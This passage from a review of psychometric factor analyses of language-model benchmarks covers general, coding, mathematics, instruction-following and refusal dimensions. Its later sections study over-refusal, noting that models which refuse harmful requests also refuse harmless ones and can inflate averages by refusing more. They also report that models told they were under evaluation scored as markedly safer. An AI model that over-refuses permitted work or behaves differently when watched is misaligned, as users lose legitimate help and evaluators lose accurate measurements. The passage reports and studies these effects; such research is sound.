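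Liang and colleagues note that some models had trained on text from The Pile, which gives them an advantage in predicting it. The five models with the best bits per byte were GPT-NeoX, GPT-J, BLOOM and two sizes of OPT. These are also the top five on the language modelling factor, and all are open models, which anyone can download. The gap between them and the commercial models could reflect training data as easily as ability.

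However, BLiMP doesn't use bits per byte and still loads at 0.80, so the factor is more than a quirk of one unit of measurement. Dyck, where the model has to produce the missing brackets itself, also has its highest loading on this factor, although only at 0.45 and only in the maximum likelihood solution. Liang and colleagues had also noticed, without factor analysis, that bits per byte on The Pile predicted accuracy on other tasks poorly. This supports a separate dimension but does not explain what it is. A researcher could find out by testing the same knowledge of grammar both through probabilities and by asking the model which sentence is correct, but the 27 tasks contain no such pair.

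### What the tasks left out

Burnell and colleagues call for a replication with more models and accept that naming factors is partly subjective. They point out that HELM's designers chose many tasks for their format, such as question answering, rather than for the mental abilities they require. A single task may therefore depend on several abilities.

They nevertheless suggest that if three abilities explain most of the differences between models, a short benchmark with a few tasks for each ability could replace dozens of tasks, and the three scores could help predict results on new tasks. This is a reasonable hope for models like those in the sample. However, the reasoning scale mostly separates two models from the rest, and it might not rank ordinary models well.

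The number of factors, three, also depends on the tasks. Burnell and colleagues note that HELM did not test creative writing, and say that new kinds of task may reveal further factors. Their 27 tasks also leave out programming. HELM did include models specialised in code, such as code-davinci-002, which solved 52.1% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 35.0% for text-davinci-002. That model is not among the 29 that Burnell and colleagues analysed, so their study could not show whether coding is a separate ability or part of reasoning.

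## Coding and mathematics

The HELM tasks included no programming, and a factor analysis of them put mathematics on the same factor as other reasoning tasks. Later studies added coding benchmarks and models trained mainly on code. In these data, coding separates fairly clearly from general ability. Mathematics is harder to isolate because it often shares a dimension with coding, and because much of the difference between models depends on when and how developers trained them.

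### Three components in 77 base models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 open base models, which have no instruction tuning. The models came from 21 families, each made up of models with similar training but different sizes. Four families, with 14 models in total, specialise in code: CodeLlama, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder.

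Of the eight benchmarks, only GSM8K tests mathematics and only HumanEval tests programming. In HumanEval, a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. The other six are MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA and XWinograd, a multilingual test similar to WinoGrande.

In Ruan and colleagues' analysis of eight benchmarks, the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They describe the first as general capability, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. The second, which they call reasoning, emphasises mathematics (GSM8K) and coding (HumanEval). The third mainly reflects HumanEval. Mathematics therefore has no component of its own in this sample.

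With one benchmark per subject, a component that depends mostly on HumanEval is weak evidence for a coding ability, because it combines coding skill with anything else peculiar to HumanEval. Separating coding skill from those other influences would require at least one more coding benchmark.

The 97% figure also needs some care because Ruan and colleagues centred the scores but did not rescale them, which gives more weight to benchmarks with widely spread scores. The best and worst models are 0.62 apart on HellaSwag but 0.29 apart on TruthfulQA. In the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fall from 0.48 to 0.33 between the smallest and the largest model, while HellaSwag scores rise from 0.27 to 0.70. A benchmark with a narrow spread can therefore disagree strongly with the others and still add little to the total variance.

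The analysis gave similar components for instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the top three components explained about 98.6% of the variance. That sample had only seven benchmarks, and its models ranged from GPT-4 to Dolly, which solved no HumanEval problems. Such large differences in overall level leave little variance for other factors to explain.

Ruan and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative weights. They could interpret the resulting components as abilities such as reasoning and language understanding. These components can correlate and have no natural order of importance, so the method does not determine how many abilities there are.

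### Why coding separates in this sample

The individual scores show where a coding component could come from. CodeLlama models are Llama 2 models trained further on code, so the two families allow a fairly direct comparison.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
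| CodeLlama | 70 billion | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| OPT | 66 billion | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

The extra training raised HumanEval scores by 0.21 to 0.25 and lowered scores on the other two benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama outscores the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HumanEval. StarCoder and OPT differ in the same way, although they have less in common.

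Within a model family trained on roughly the same data, coding scores mostly rise with other benchmark scores. Across the seven Qwen1.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, HumanEval scores rise from 0.12 to 0.45, and each larger model also does better on MMLU and HellaSwag. Qwen1.5 alone therefore gives little reason to propose a separate coding factor, which appears when the sample mixes models trained on very different amounts of code.

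Training on code changed some scores and not others, as one would expect if coding were partly separate from general knowledge. The coding factor is therefore not necessarily an artefact, but its size depends on how many code models the analyst includes.

### Predicting other tasks

Ruan and colleagues extracted components mainly to forecast performance. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Fitting one usually requires several models from a single family. The observational scaling laws that Ruan and colleagues propose use existing models from many families, assuming that families share the same underlying capabilities but differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

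For a model in family f, with training compute C, the assumptions are

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

accuracy ≈ σ(β · S + α)

S contains the model's values on the three components. θ_f and ν_f describe how family f converts compute into capabilities. In the second equation, β and α are specific to the task being predicted, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The researcher can calculate S directly from benchmark scores, so the second equation also works for models with unknown training compute, such as GPT-4.

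To test the method, the study fitted these curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the results of the other 30. The components gave better predictions than compute on tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On agent benchmarks, which require a model to act over many steps, the weaker models' results also accurately predicted GPT-4's. The researchers published their formulas in advance, and these later predicted the results of 20 newer models reasonably well.

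Three components gave the most reliable predictions overall, although two did as well on some agent tasks. These results are better evidence for the later components than their share of the variance is, since noise in HumanEval alone should not help predict other tasks. However, the results do not independently confirm those components, because the researchers chose to use three partly because that number performed well in these experiments.

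The fitted formulas can also be rewritten as weights on the original benchmarks. The table gives four of these weights for each predicted task. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

| Predicted task | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 1.02 | 5.73 | 1.21 | −0.08 |
| AgentBench | 2.34 | 0.32 | −0.42 | 2.63 |
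| AgentBoard | −0.10 | −0.55 | 2.28 | 3.36 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 1.53 | 1.22 | left out | 1.92 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 5.03 | −0.10 | left out | 2.58 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought | 0.84 | 1.57 | left out | 5.62 |

HumanEval scores have a high weight in predicting the agent benchmarks and BIG-Bench Hard, but do not help predict scrambled words. They also help predict GSM8K, which fits the finding that mathematics and coding share a component. Coding scores seem to contain information about multi-step problem solving that HellaSwag scores lack.

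The individual weights are unreliable because the benchmarks correlate so strongly. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd, a test of pronoun resolution, has the highest weight (34.27), followed by HumanEval (20.39). It is implausible that subtraction depends mainly on resolving pronouns. The high HumanEval weights are more believable because they recur across several tasks, but they do not show that coding ability causes success on those tasks.

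### Training compute and later components

Later components should also rise with compute if they measure further kinds of general progress. Ruan and colleagues found that they generally do within a model family, but less consistently than the first component, which closely follows the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high the best models score at each level of pre-training compute, the compute spent before instruction tuning and other later training. They set this boundary at the 98th percentile of scores, which is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. In data from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, three components explained about 95% of the variance. The boundary of the first component rose clearly with compute, while those of the second and third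 were almost flat.

The two results are compatible. Within one family, developers tend to keep the training data similar, so extra compute improves the skills those data cover. Across families, data and post-training differ, and these differences can outweigh the effect of compute. A flat boundary therefore suggests that models differ on the later components mainly because of choices other than the amount of pre-training.

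Part of the flatness follows from the method, however. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another, so the more closely the first one tracks compute, the less closely the others can. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, and an upper boundary describes only one end of it, so the upper end could stay flat while the lower end changes. Version 2 of the leaderboard has no coding benchmark, so its second and third components cannot be the ones that Ruan and colleagues found.

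Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores a model with 13 billion parameters could attain in 2022 and in 2026, the first and last years of their data. On the hardest level of MATH, the estimate rose from 0.03 to 0.94. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Model size was constant, so the rise must come from other changes, such as better data or training methods.

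On MMLU-Pro, base models score close to the best models with further training, but on MATH they score far below them. Much of the progress in mathematics therefore seems to come from training after the base model is complete. Among frontier models, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between compute and scores on MATH or on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition. Scores on the science questions of GPQA, however, rose with compute.

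Mathematics can therefore form a separate factor from knowledge when a sample mixes models from different years, or models with and without recent post-training methods. Some of the rise could also come from test questions that leaked into the training data. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models released after the 2025 AIME did better on it than their scores on the older MATH-500 would predict. The difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Their test cannot detect leaked MATH-500 questions, because all the models were newer than that set.

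### Differences between coding tasks

A benchmark with many coding tasks can show whether coding is a single ability. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed pass or fail results from 153 models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks. The first component explained 16.5% of the variance, the second 3.8% and the third 2.2%.

The first component measures general programming ability. Its share is small next to the 80% above, but single tasks are much noisier than benchmark averages. If every pair of the 1,140 tasks correlated at 0.13, the average size of the correlations in BigCodeBench, the first component would explain only 13% of the variance, but total scores on two halves of the benchmark would correlate at 0.99. A small first component is therefore not evidence that coding consists of many abilities.

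The second component separates code-specialised models, such as Magicoder and AutoCoder, from general-purpose ones, such as DeepSeek-R1. Sha and Zhao checked this against the purpose stated in each model's documentation and obtained an AUC of 0.94. For a random pair with one model from each group, the scores on this component fall in the expected order 94% of the time. The third component separates instruction-tuned models from base models.

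The second component shows that specialised and general models tend to pass different coding tasks, even at the same overall level. It cannot show that coding differs from other abilities, because all the tasks here involve coding. Training on code is one possible reason for the difference between the groups, but they also differ in other ways. For example, DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and newer than Magicoder.

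Eight components exceeded what the researchers found in shuffled data, but when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the models, only the first was clearly stable and the second marginally so. The third component's link with instruction tuning is therefore tentative, as are appealing interpretations of later components, such as the ninth, which contrasts web-scraping with data-analysis tasks.

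Varying the subject of tasks adds surprisingly few dimensions to a benchmark. Sha and Zhao measured the effective number of dimensions in a set of tasks with an index that equals 1 if one component explains everything and k if k components explain equal shares. A hundred tasks that all use pandas, a library for data tables, scored about 18, and a hundred tasks from seven libraries scored about 19. These raw values overstate the number of real dimensions, but the comparison suggests that adding more libraries would not make the benchmark much broader.

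Release date matters for coding too. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the second component distinguishes agents released before 2025 from later ones with an AUC of 0.97. Sha and Zhao attribute this to a change in how agents navigate a code base. As with mathematics, a new training or working method can be mistaken for a new ability.

### Correlations within and between categories

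Correlations between whole benchmarks seem to give less support for separate abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding, and Epoch AI sees this as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities.

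A gap of 0.11 is still compatible with specific factors. If every pair of benchmarks had exactly these correlations, a bifactor model would give the following shares of each benchmark's variance:

| Source of variance | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | correlation between categories | 0.68 |
| Specific factor for the category | 0.79 − 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Unique to the benchmark | 1 − 0.79 | 0.21 |

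The specific factor explains 11% of the total variance, a third of what the general factor leaves unexplained. Its loadings would be √0.11 = 0.33, compared with 0.82 for the general factor.

The difference looks larger when expressed as correlated abilities. Coding and mathematics would correlate at 0.68/0.79 = 0.86, since the variance unique to single benchmarks no longer lowers the correlation. Among models with exactly average coding ability, mathematical ability would still have a standard deviation of about 0.51, compared with 1 among all models. This could matter a lot to someone choosing between models of similar overall quality.

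As in the six-task example, Kaiser's rule would probably discard such factors. A component that contrasts categories would meet the rule only if each category had eight or more benchmarks, and the categories here average about four.

These calculations treat medians as a complete correlation matrix, so they show what is possible rather than estimate real factors. A difference of 0.11 is also uncertain, because some correlations may be based on as few as five models. The "other" category probably lowers the within-category median, because its benchmarks need not share a subject.

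### How long time spans hide specific factors

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results spanning many years tend to correlate highly, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any task. It gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete and include results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its disagreements with other benchmarks are more likely to show.

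The shares above give an idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose that models selected from a shorter period have half the standard deviation in general ability, but the same specific and unique variances. The general variance falls from 0.68 to 0.17, and the total from 1 to 0.49. The correlation within a category is now (0.17 + 0.11)/0.49 = 0.57, and between categories it is 0.17/0.49 = 0.35. The gap between the two correlations doubles from 0.11 to 0.22, although the specific factors have not changed.

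Missing scores can also distort how benchmarks are grouped, because developers rarely test old models on new benchmarks. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* describes an attempt to group benchmarks in Epoch AI's data by content, but the first version ended up grouping them by release date, since benchmarks from the same period had results for the same models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found some separation between mathematics and other work in a component analysis of similar data. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and filled in missing scores from similar cases. The first component captured about half of the variance. The second had positive weights for tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for vision and for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.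 The five models with the highest values on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 and other OpenAI models had the lowest.

The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. The analyst suspects that it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, which did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics. If so, scores on agentic work and mathematics diverge because developers invested in them differently. Uneven ability also affects specialised models, which Epoch AI notes may score low on its single capability index despite being very capable in their own field.

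## Instruction following and safety behaviour

Developers decide, mostly in the later stages of training, how closely a model should follow instructions and which requests it should refuse. These decisions can greatly change a model's responses while barely changing how well it solves problems. Statistical analyses recover dimensions for both kinds of behaviour, but it is less clear that these dimensions represent abilities, as a mathematics factor might.

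### A causal model of six benchmarks

Factor analysis shows which scores vary together, but not whether one ability affects another. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the direction of such effects from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

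Many of the 4,576 models on that leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. Jin and colleagues identified the base model for 3,360 of the models from names, architectures and parameter counts, and they treat it as a common cause of benchmark scores. A strong base model raises the scores of all models fine-tuned from it on most benchmarks, so two benchmarks can correlate across the leaderboard even if neither of the abilities they measure influences the other. Comparing only models with the same base removes this source of correlation.

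Three principal components explained nearly all of the variance (about 97%), as in Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the same leaderboard. Jin and colleagues then repeated the analysis separately for the eight most common base models. In five of these groups the three components spanned nearly the same space, but the groups based on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-0.5B differed clearly. The final analysis covers over 1,500 models based on Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They left out Qwen2-7B because the causal model fitted best without it.

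The causal model has two equations:

x = Gz

z_i = Σ_j w_ij z_j + s_i ε_i

The vector x contains a model's six benchmark scores, and z contains its values on three factors. G converts factors into scores and is the same for every base model. In the second equation, each factor is a weighted sum of the factors that influence it, plus its own source ε_i with strength s_i. The weights w_ij are the arrows of a causal graph and may differ between base models. An arrow from A to B means that changing A also changes B, but not the reverse.

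### How the order of the factors can be found

Correlations cannot settle the direction of an arrow any more than they can settle a rotation. If A and B both follow a normal distribution, "A influences B" and "B influences A" fit the data equally well. Jin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the structure under stronger assumptions:

- The arrows contain no loops, and the sources are independent of one another among models with the same base.
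- No source follows a normal distribution, and within each group the sources have different distributions.
- There are at least as many base models as factors, and the weights of the arrows vary enough between base models.

The method, Hierarchical Component Analysis, starts by applying independent component analysis to each group of models. This technique looks for statistically independent weighted sums of the scores, which is possible only because the sources are not normally distributed. It yields three sources per group, in no particular order.

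The algorithm then compares the groups. No other factor influences the one at the top of the hierarchy, so its source should be the same weighted sum of benchmarks in every group, apart from scale. The source of the next factor is proportional to z₂ − w₂₁z₁. This sum changes from group to group because the weight w₂₁ does, but the part left after removing the direction of z₁ should be the same in every group. The algorithm tries every matching and order of the sources and keeps the combination that best fits this pattern.

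Jin and colleagues measure the remaining error with an inexactness coefficient, which is 0 when the sources are fully independent. Their best solution has a value of 0.04, which means that in the worst-fitting group, other sources contribute an average of about 4% of the variance of each supposedly independent source. That is a good fit, but the algorithm imposes a hierarchy on any data it receives, and the researchers chose the set of base models that fitted best.

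Even with perfect data, each recovered factor may be a mixture of the true factor and the factors above it, so Jin and colleagues subtracted multiples of the higher factors to align each one with a single benchmark. BIG-Bench Hard predicts z₁ with an R² of 0.94, IFEval predicts z₂ with 0.90, and the hardest level of MATH predicts z₃ with 1.00. They interpret z₁ as general capability, z₂ as instruction following and z₃ as advanced mathematical reasoning.

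| Base model | General → instruction following | Instruction following → mathematics | General → mathematics, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | 0.54 | −0.22 |

The sizes of these weights depend on the alignment. For example, subtracting a multiple of z₁ from z₂ lowers the weight in the general → instruction following column by the same amount for every base model. So the data determine how much that weight differs between base models, but not how large it is.

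With the published alignment, general capability accounts for only 14 to 38% of the variance in instruction following, depending on the base model. The rest comes from a source specific to instruction following. This supports treating instruction following as a partly separate dimension, without relying on differences between base models.

### Do the arrows survive an experiment?

General capability seems to come mainly from pre-training. Among officially released models, a curve based on pre-training compute, with an adjustment for fine-tuning, explains 60% of the variance in MMLU-Pro scores and 57% in BIG-Bench Hard scores, but only 36% in IFEval scores. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on BIG-Bench Hard, the models' scores on it improved only marginally. Both results are consistent with a general factor that fine-tuning hardly changes, but they do not show that this factor improves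 instruction following.

The arrow from instruction following to mathematics is easier to test. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the roughly 500 IFEval prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. If the graph is right, MATH scores should rise too. The predicted rise is each model's IFEval gain multiplied by the instruction factor's weight on IFEval (0.93) and by the weight of the arrow. The figures are percentages or percentage points.

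| Base model | IFEval before and after | MATH before and after | Predicted MATH gain | Actual MATH gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12, 50 | 5, 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33, 50 | 23, 28 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36, 55 | 29, 32 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16, 63 | 13, 12 | not in the graph | −1 |

Both Qwen models improved, as predicted, but one improved by half the predicted amount and the other by a third. Llama-3-8B did not improve. Jin and colleagues consider the larger effect in Qwen consistent with its larger weights. But the IFEval score of Llama-3-8B rose about twice as much as those of the Qwen models, which should have made up for its smaller weight.

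Fine-tuning on the IFEval prompts is also an imperfect test, because a model can learn to answer those prompts without getting better at following instructions in general. The instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard show larger average gains on MATH over their base models (from 29 to 55% for Qwen2.5-14B). These averages leave out models specialised in mathematics, but the others may have trained on mathematics problems too, so the gains don't isolate the effect of instruction following.

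In their blog post of the same title (2025), Jin and colleagues report another check that added models based on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The instruction-following and mathematics factors stayed similar, but the top factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and IFEval scores. They conclude that the link from general capability to instruction following is more sensitive to the choice of base models than the link from instruction following to mathematics.

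Six benchmarks are too few to confirm what the factors mean. Only IFEval tests instruction following directly, so the data can't show whether z₂ would predict how well models follow other kinds of instruction. MATH is the only mathematics benchmark, and z₃ is nearly identical to it. MATH also has a weight of 0.77 in z₂, so part of the association between z₂ and z₃ comes from both factors using the MATH scores.

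Even a real causal link could be narrower than it sounds, because a model may solve a MATH problem and still lose the point by giving the answer in the wrong format. Jin and colleagues themselves warn that some gains on MATH after fine-tuning may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematics.

### Instruction following as a skill in other models

Maia Polo and colleagues' *Sloth* (2024) uses latent skills for prediction rather than causal explanation. It assumes that a few skills determine performance on many benchmarks, and it predicts those skills from a language model's parameter count and amount of training text. As in the observational scaling laws, model families may differ in efficiency. Sloth can forecast a language model's scores before anyone trains it. Maia Polo and colleagues also used the estimated skills to predict performance on coding and emotional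 intelligence tasks.

A model's size and training text should predict its knowledge better than its ability to follow instructions, judging by the weak relation between compute and IFEval scores in the leaderboard data. Differences between model families can account for some of the effect of later training, but a developer may also release several models in the same family and of the same size with different instruction tuning.

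*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) follows Maia Polo and colleagues and combines both versions of the leaderboard. It describes four skills, each corresponding to one benchmark: mathematics (MATH), instruction following (IFEval), common sense (HellaSwag) and logical or linguistic reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard). Instruction following again means doing well on IFEval. Maimon and colleagues also report an instruction-following factor, one of eight from a much broader set of 44 tasks.

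Federiakin's *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that a factor model assumes the same loadings for every test-taker, but a leaderboard may contain subpopulations for which the same benchmark works differently. Jin and colleagues found such differences between base models, so an instruction-following factor estimated from all 4,576 models would average over groups with different patterns. Federiakin adds that vague definitions of what the benchmarks measure limit how far the dependencies between benchmarks can be interpreted.

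### Safety and general reasoning in BenchMIRT

Benchmark averages can hide differences between questions. Item response models avoid this by working with the individual answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give the general formula for a model with several dimensions:

P(x_mj = 1) = σ(a_j · θ_m + d_j)

The left side is the probability that language model m passes question j. θ_m lists the model's position on each dimension, and a_j lists the question's discriminations, which serve as loadings. d_j makes the question easier or harder for every model, and σ is again an S-shaped curve.

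Suppose a question has a discrimination of 0.2 for reasoning and 1.5 for safety, and d_j is 0. An average model has a 0.5 probability of passing it. The probability rises to 0.82 for a model one unit above average on safety, but only to 0.55 for a model one unit above average on reasoning. Because the terms are added, a high value on one dimension can compensate for a low value on the other.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is a model of this type fitted to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions come from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. Ai2 did not give the algorithm the group labels, but the algorithm still recovered two dominant dimensions that match the groups.

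The table shows how 11 of the 16 benchmarks correlate with the two dimensions. Ai2 reports negative correlations between safety benchmarks and the safety dimension. The direction of a dimension is arbitrary, so the safety column here reverses Ai2's signs to make positive values mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Correct answers to exam questions | 0.97 | 0.21 |
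| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| MATH | Solving competition problems | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| WildGuardTest | Safe responses to varied prompts | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful but not harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
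| ToxiGen | Avoiding toxic text about social groups | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Answering without relying on stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and obtained the same two dimensions each time. This shows that the algorithm reliably finds this solution in these data, but not that other models or benchmarks would produce it. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of evaluations could reveal different dimensions. With six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, a division between reasoning and safety is the most likely result. Safety scores could still have followed general reasoning, but for most of the ten safety benchmarks they do not.

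BBQ is the clearest exception. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson booking an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what to avoid a stereotype about age. A low score may therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than social bias. BBQ also had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor in the HELM data, but two unusual models could have produced that result. BenchMIRT finds a similar result with a different set of models, which makes the link between BBQ and reasoning much more credible.

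Models that reason better score lower on WMDP because they know more. The benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone misuse a biological agent or attack a computer system, and the desired response is to refuse or fail to supply it. Their lower scores are therefore weak evidence of whether they would help someone use that knowledge.

Other benchmarks combine different kinds of question. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless, and scores on these depend more on general reasoning than on safety. In HarmBench, scores on harmful requests depend on safety, with or without added context, but scores on requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics depend on it much less. A model that hasn't memorized the lyrics may pass without refusing.

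*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also separates these three groups of HarmBench questions in a confirmatory model, with one factor for each. An alternative model has seven factors based on the subject of the harm. The paper chooses the three-factor model for its simplicity, which doesn't establish that the format of a request matters more than its subject.

BenchMIRT has no separate dimension for instruction following. IFEval scores mostly track general reasoning, which accounts for about half of their variance (0.72² = 0.52), more than the 14 to 38% implied by the causal model. This gap is expected because the 100 models in BenchMIRT include weak and strong base models, while the causal analysis compares models that share a base. Instruction following might also need more than one benchmark to emerge as a separate dimension.

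On new questions, BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of answers, compared with 70% for a method that uses only each model's average on the benchmark. The two dimensions thus help predict which questions a model will pass. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their results on randomly chosen new questions.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

A single safety dimension fits poorly when only safety benchmarks are analysed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 language models on eight benchmarks. They fitted a separate one-dimensional item response model to each benchmark to estimate each language model's ability on it. They then ran a factor analysis with an oblimin rotation on the estimates for the 134 language models with complete scores.

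| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

Parallel analysis also supported three factors in the version suited to factor analysis, but only two in the version based on principal components. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the result with a multidimensional model of 5,055 individual questions. A second dimension improved the log-likelihood of responses from held-out models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises additional parameters, favoured two dimensions. The researchers consider the finding of at least two dimensions robust and use three to describe further structure.

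| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | A language model judges the response |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A learned measure of text similarity, and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program looks for certain strings of text |

Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful, and higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench when they refuse harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard scores correlate at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on the other two, so models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Refusal strictness describes how readily a model refuses, so a higher value is not always better.

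The plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard combines opposing scores that partly cancel out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that a model can raise an average made up mostly of refusal benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind.

The other two factors are less well supported, because each rests on only two benchmarks. Their names are also doubtful. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, so it is odd to find it alongside TruthfulQA on a truthfulness factor. AdvBench is a set of openly harmful requests and has little obvious connection with context.

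Differences in scoring method could also explain the third factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks that use string matching, while all four on the refusal factor use a language model as judge. The two could correlate because some models refuse in stock phrases that the program matches and others refuse in different words. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at a moderate 0.58, and their factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. Scoring the same AdvBench responses with a language model would show whether the third factor depends on the scoring method.

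Safety tests for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, seem to have even less in common. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares three of them. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises risky behaviour in records of other agents, InjecAgent tests whether it resists instructions hidden in a tool's output, and AgentHarm tests whether it refuses harmful tasks. The correlation is 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

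When the analysis used ranks, which reduces the influence of outliers, parallel analysis retained no factors. The paper therefore does not infer a latent safety factor, though with only 18 to 21 models per correlation, the analysis would probably have missed a modest one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues against looking for such a factor because safety benchmarks target different harms rather than one underlying competence. It also notes strong ceiling effects, which leave few differences between models to analyse. ToxiGen, for example, has an average score of 92% in the BenchMIRT data.

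### Abilities or traces of training?

A developer's training determines what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and refusal strictness looks much more like a tendency than an ability. In one experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible and told them that they were under evaluation. This raised the models' estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69, on a scale where the standard deviation between models is roughly 1. A few sentences in the prompt shifted the estimates more than most differences between developers would, although the models' knowledge and skills had not changed.

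Instruction following depends partly on fine-tuning and partly on more general skill. Jin and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning raises IFEval scores by 13.9 points on average and lowers MMLU-Pro scores by 4.4. They caution that these are causal effects only if people fine-tune different base models for similar purposes, which is doubtful. Still, the contrast agrees with the 2023 HELM data, in which instruction-tuned models did worse at predicting text. But following an instruction can also take skill, as when a model must write something sensible within a word limit, and in BenchMIRT, models that reason better clearly do better on IFEval.

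Changes in training practice may also change the dimensions. Jin and colleagues grouped leaderboard models by upload year and found that the main components for 2022 and 2023 were similar, as were those for 2024 and 2025, but the two periods differed. They link this to earlier evidence that developers increasingly trained on material resembling the test tasks after November 2023. Newer uploads also use newer base models, which could also have contributed to the change.

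Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise loading patterns and are not validated constructs. An experiment could test the refusal factor further by training copies of one base model with different numbers of refusal examples. If scores on all the refusal benchmarks changed together while reasoning scores stayed the same, the refusal factor would reflect a choice made in training. Differences among copies with the same refusal training would then have to come from something else, such as how well each copy recognises a disguised harmful request.

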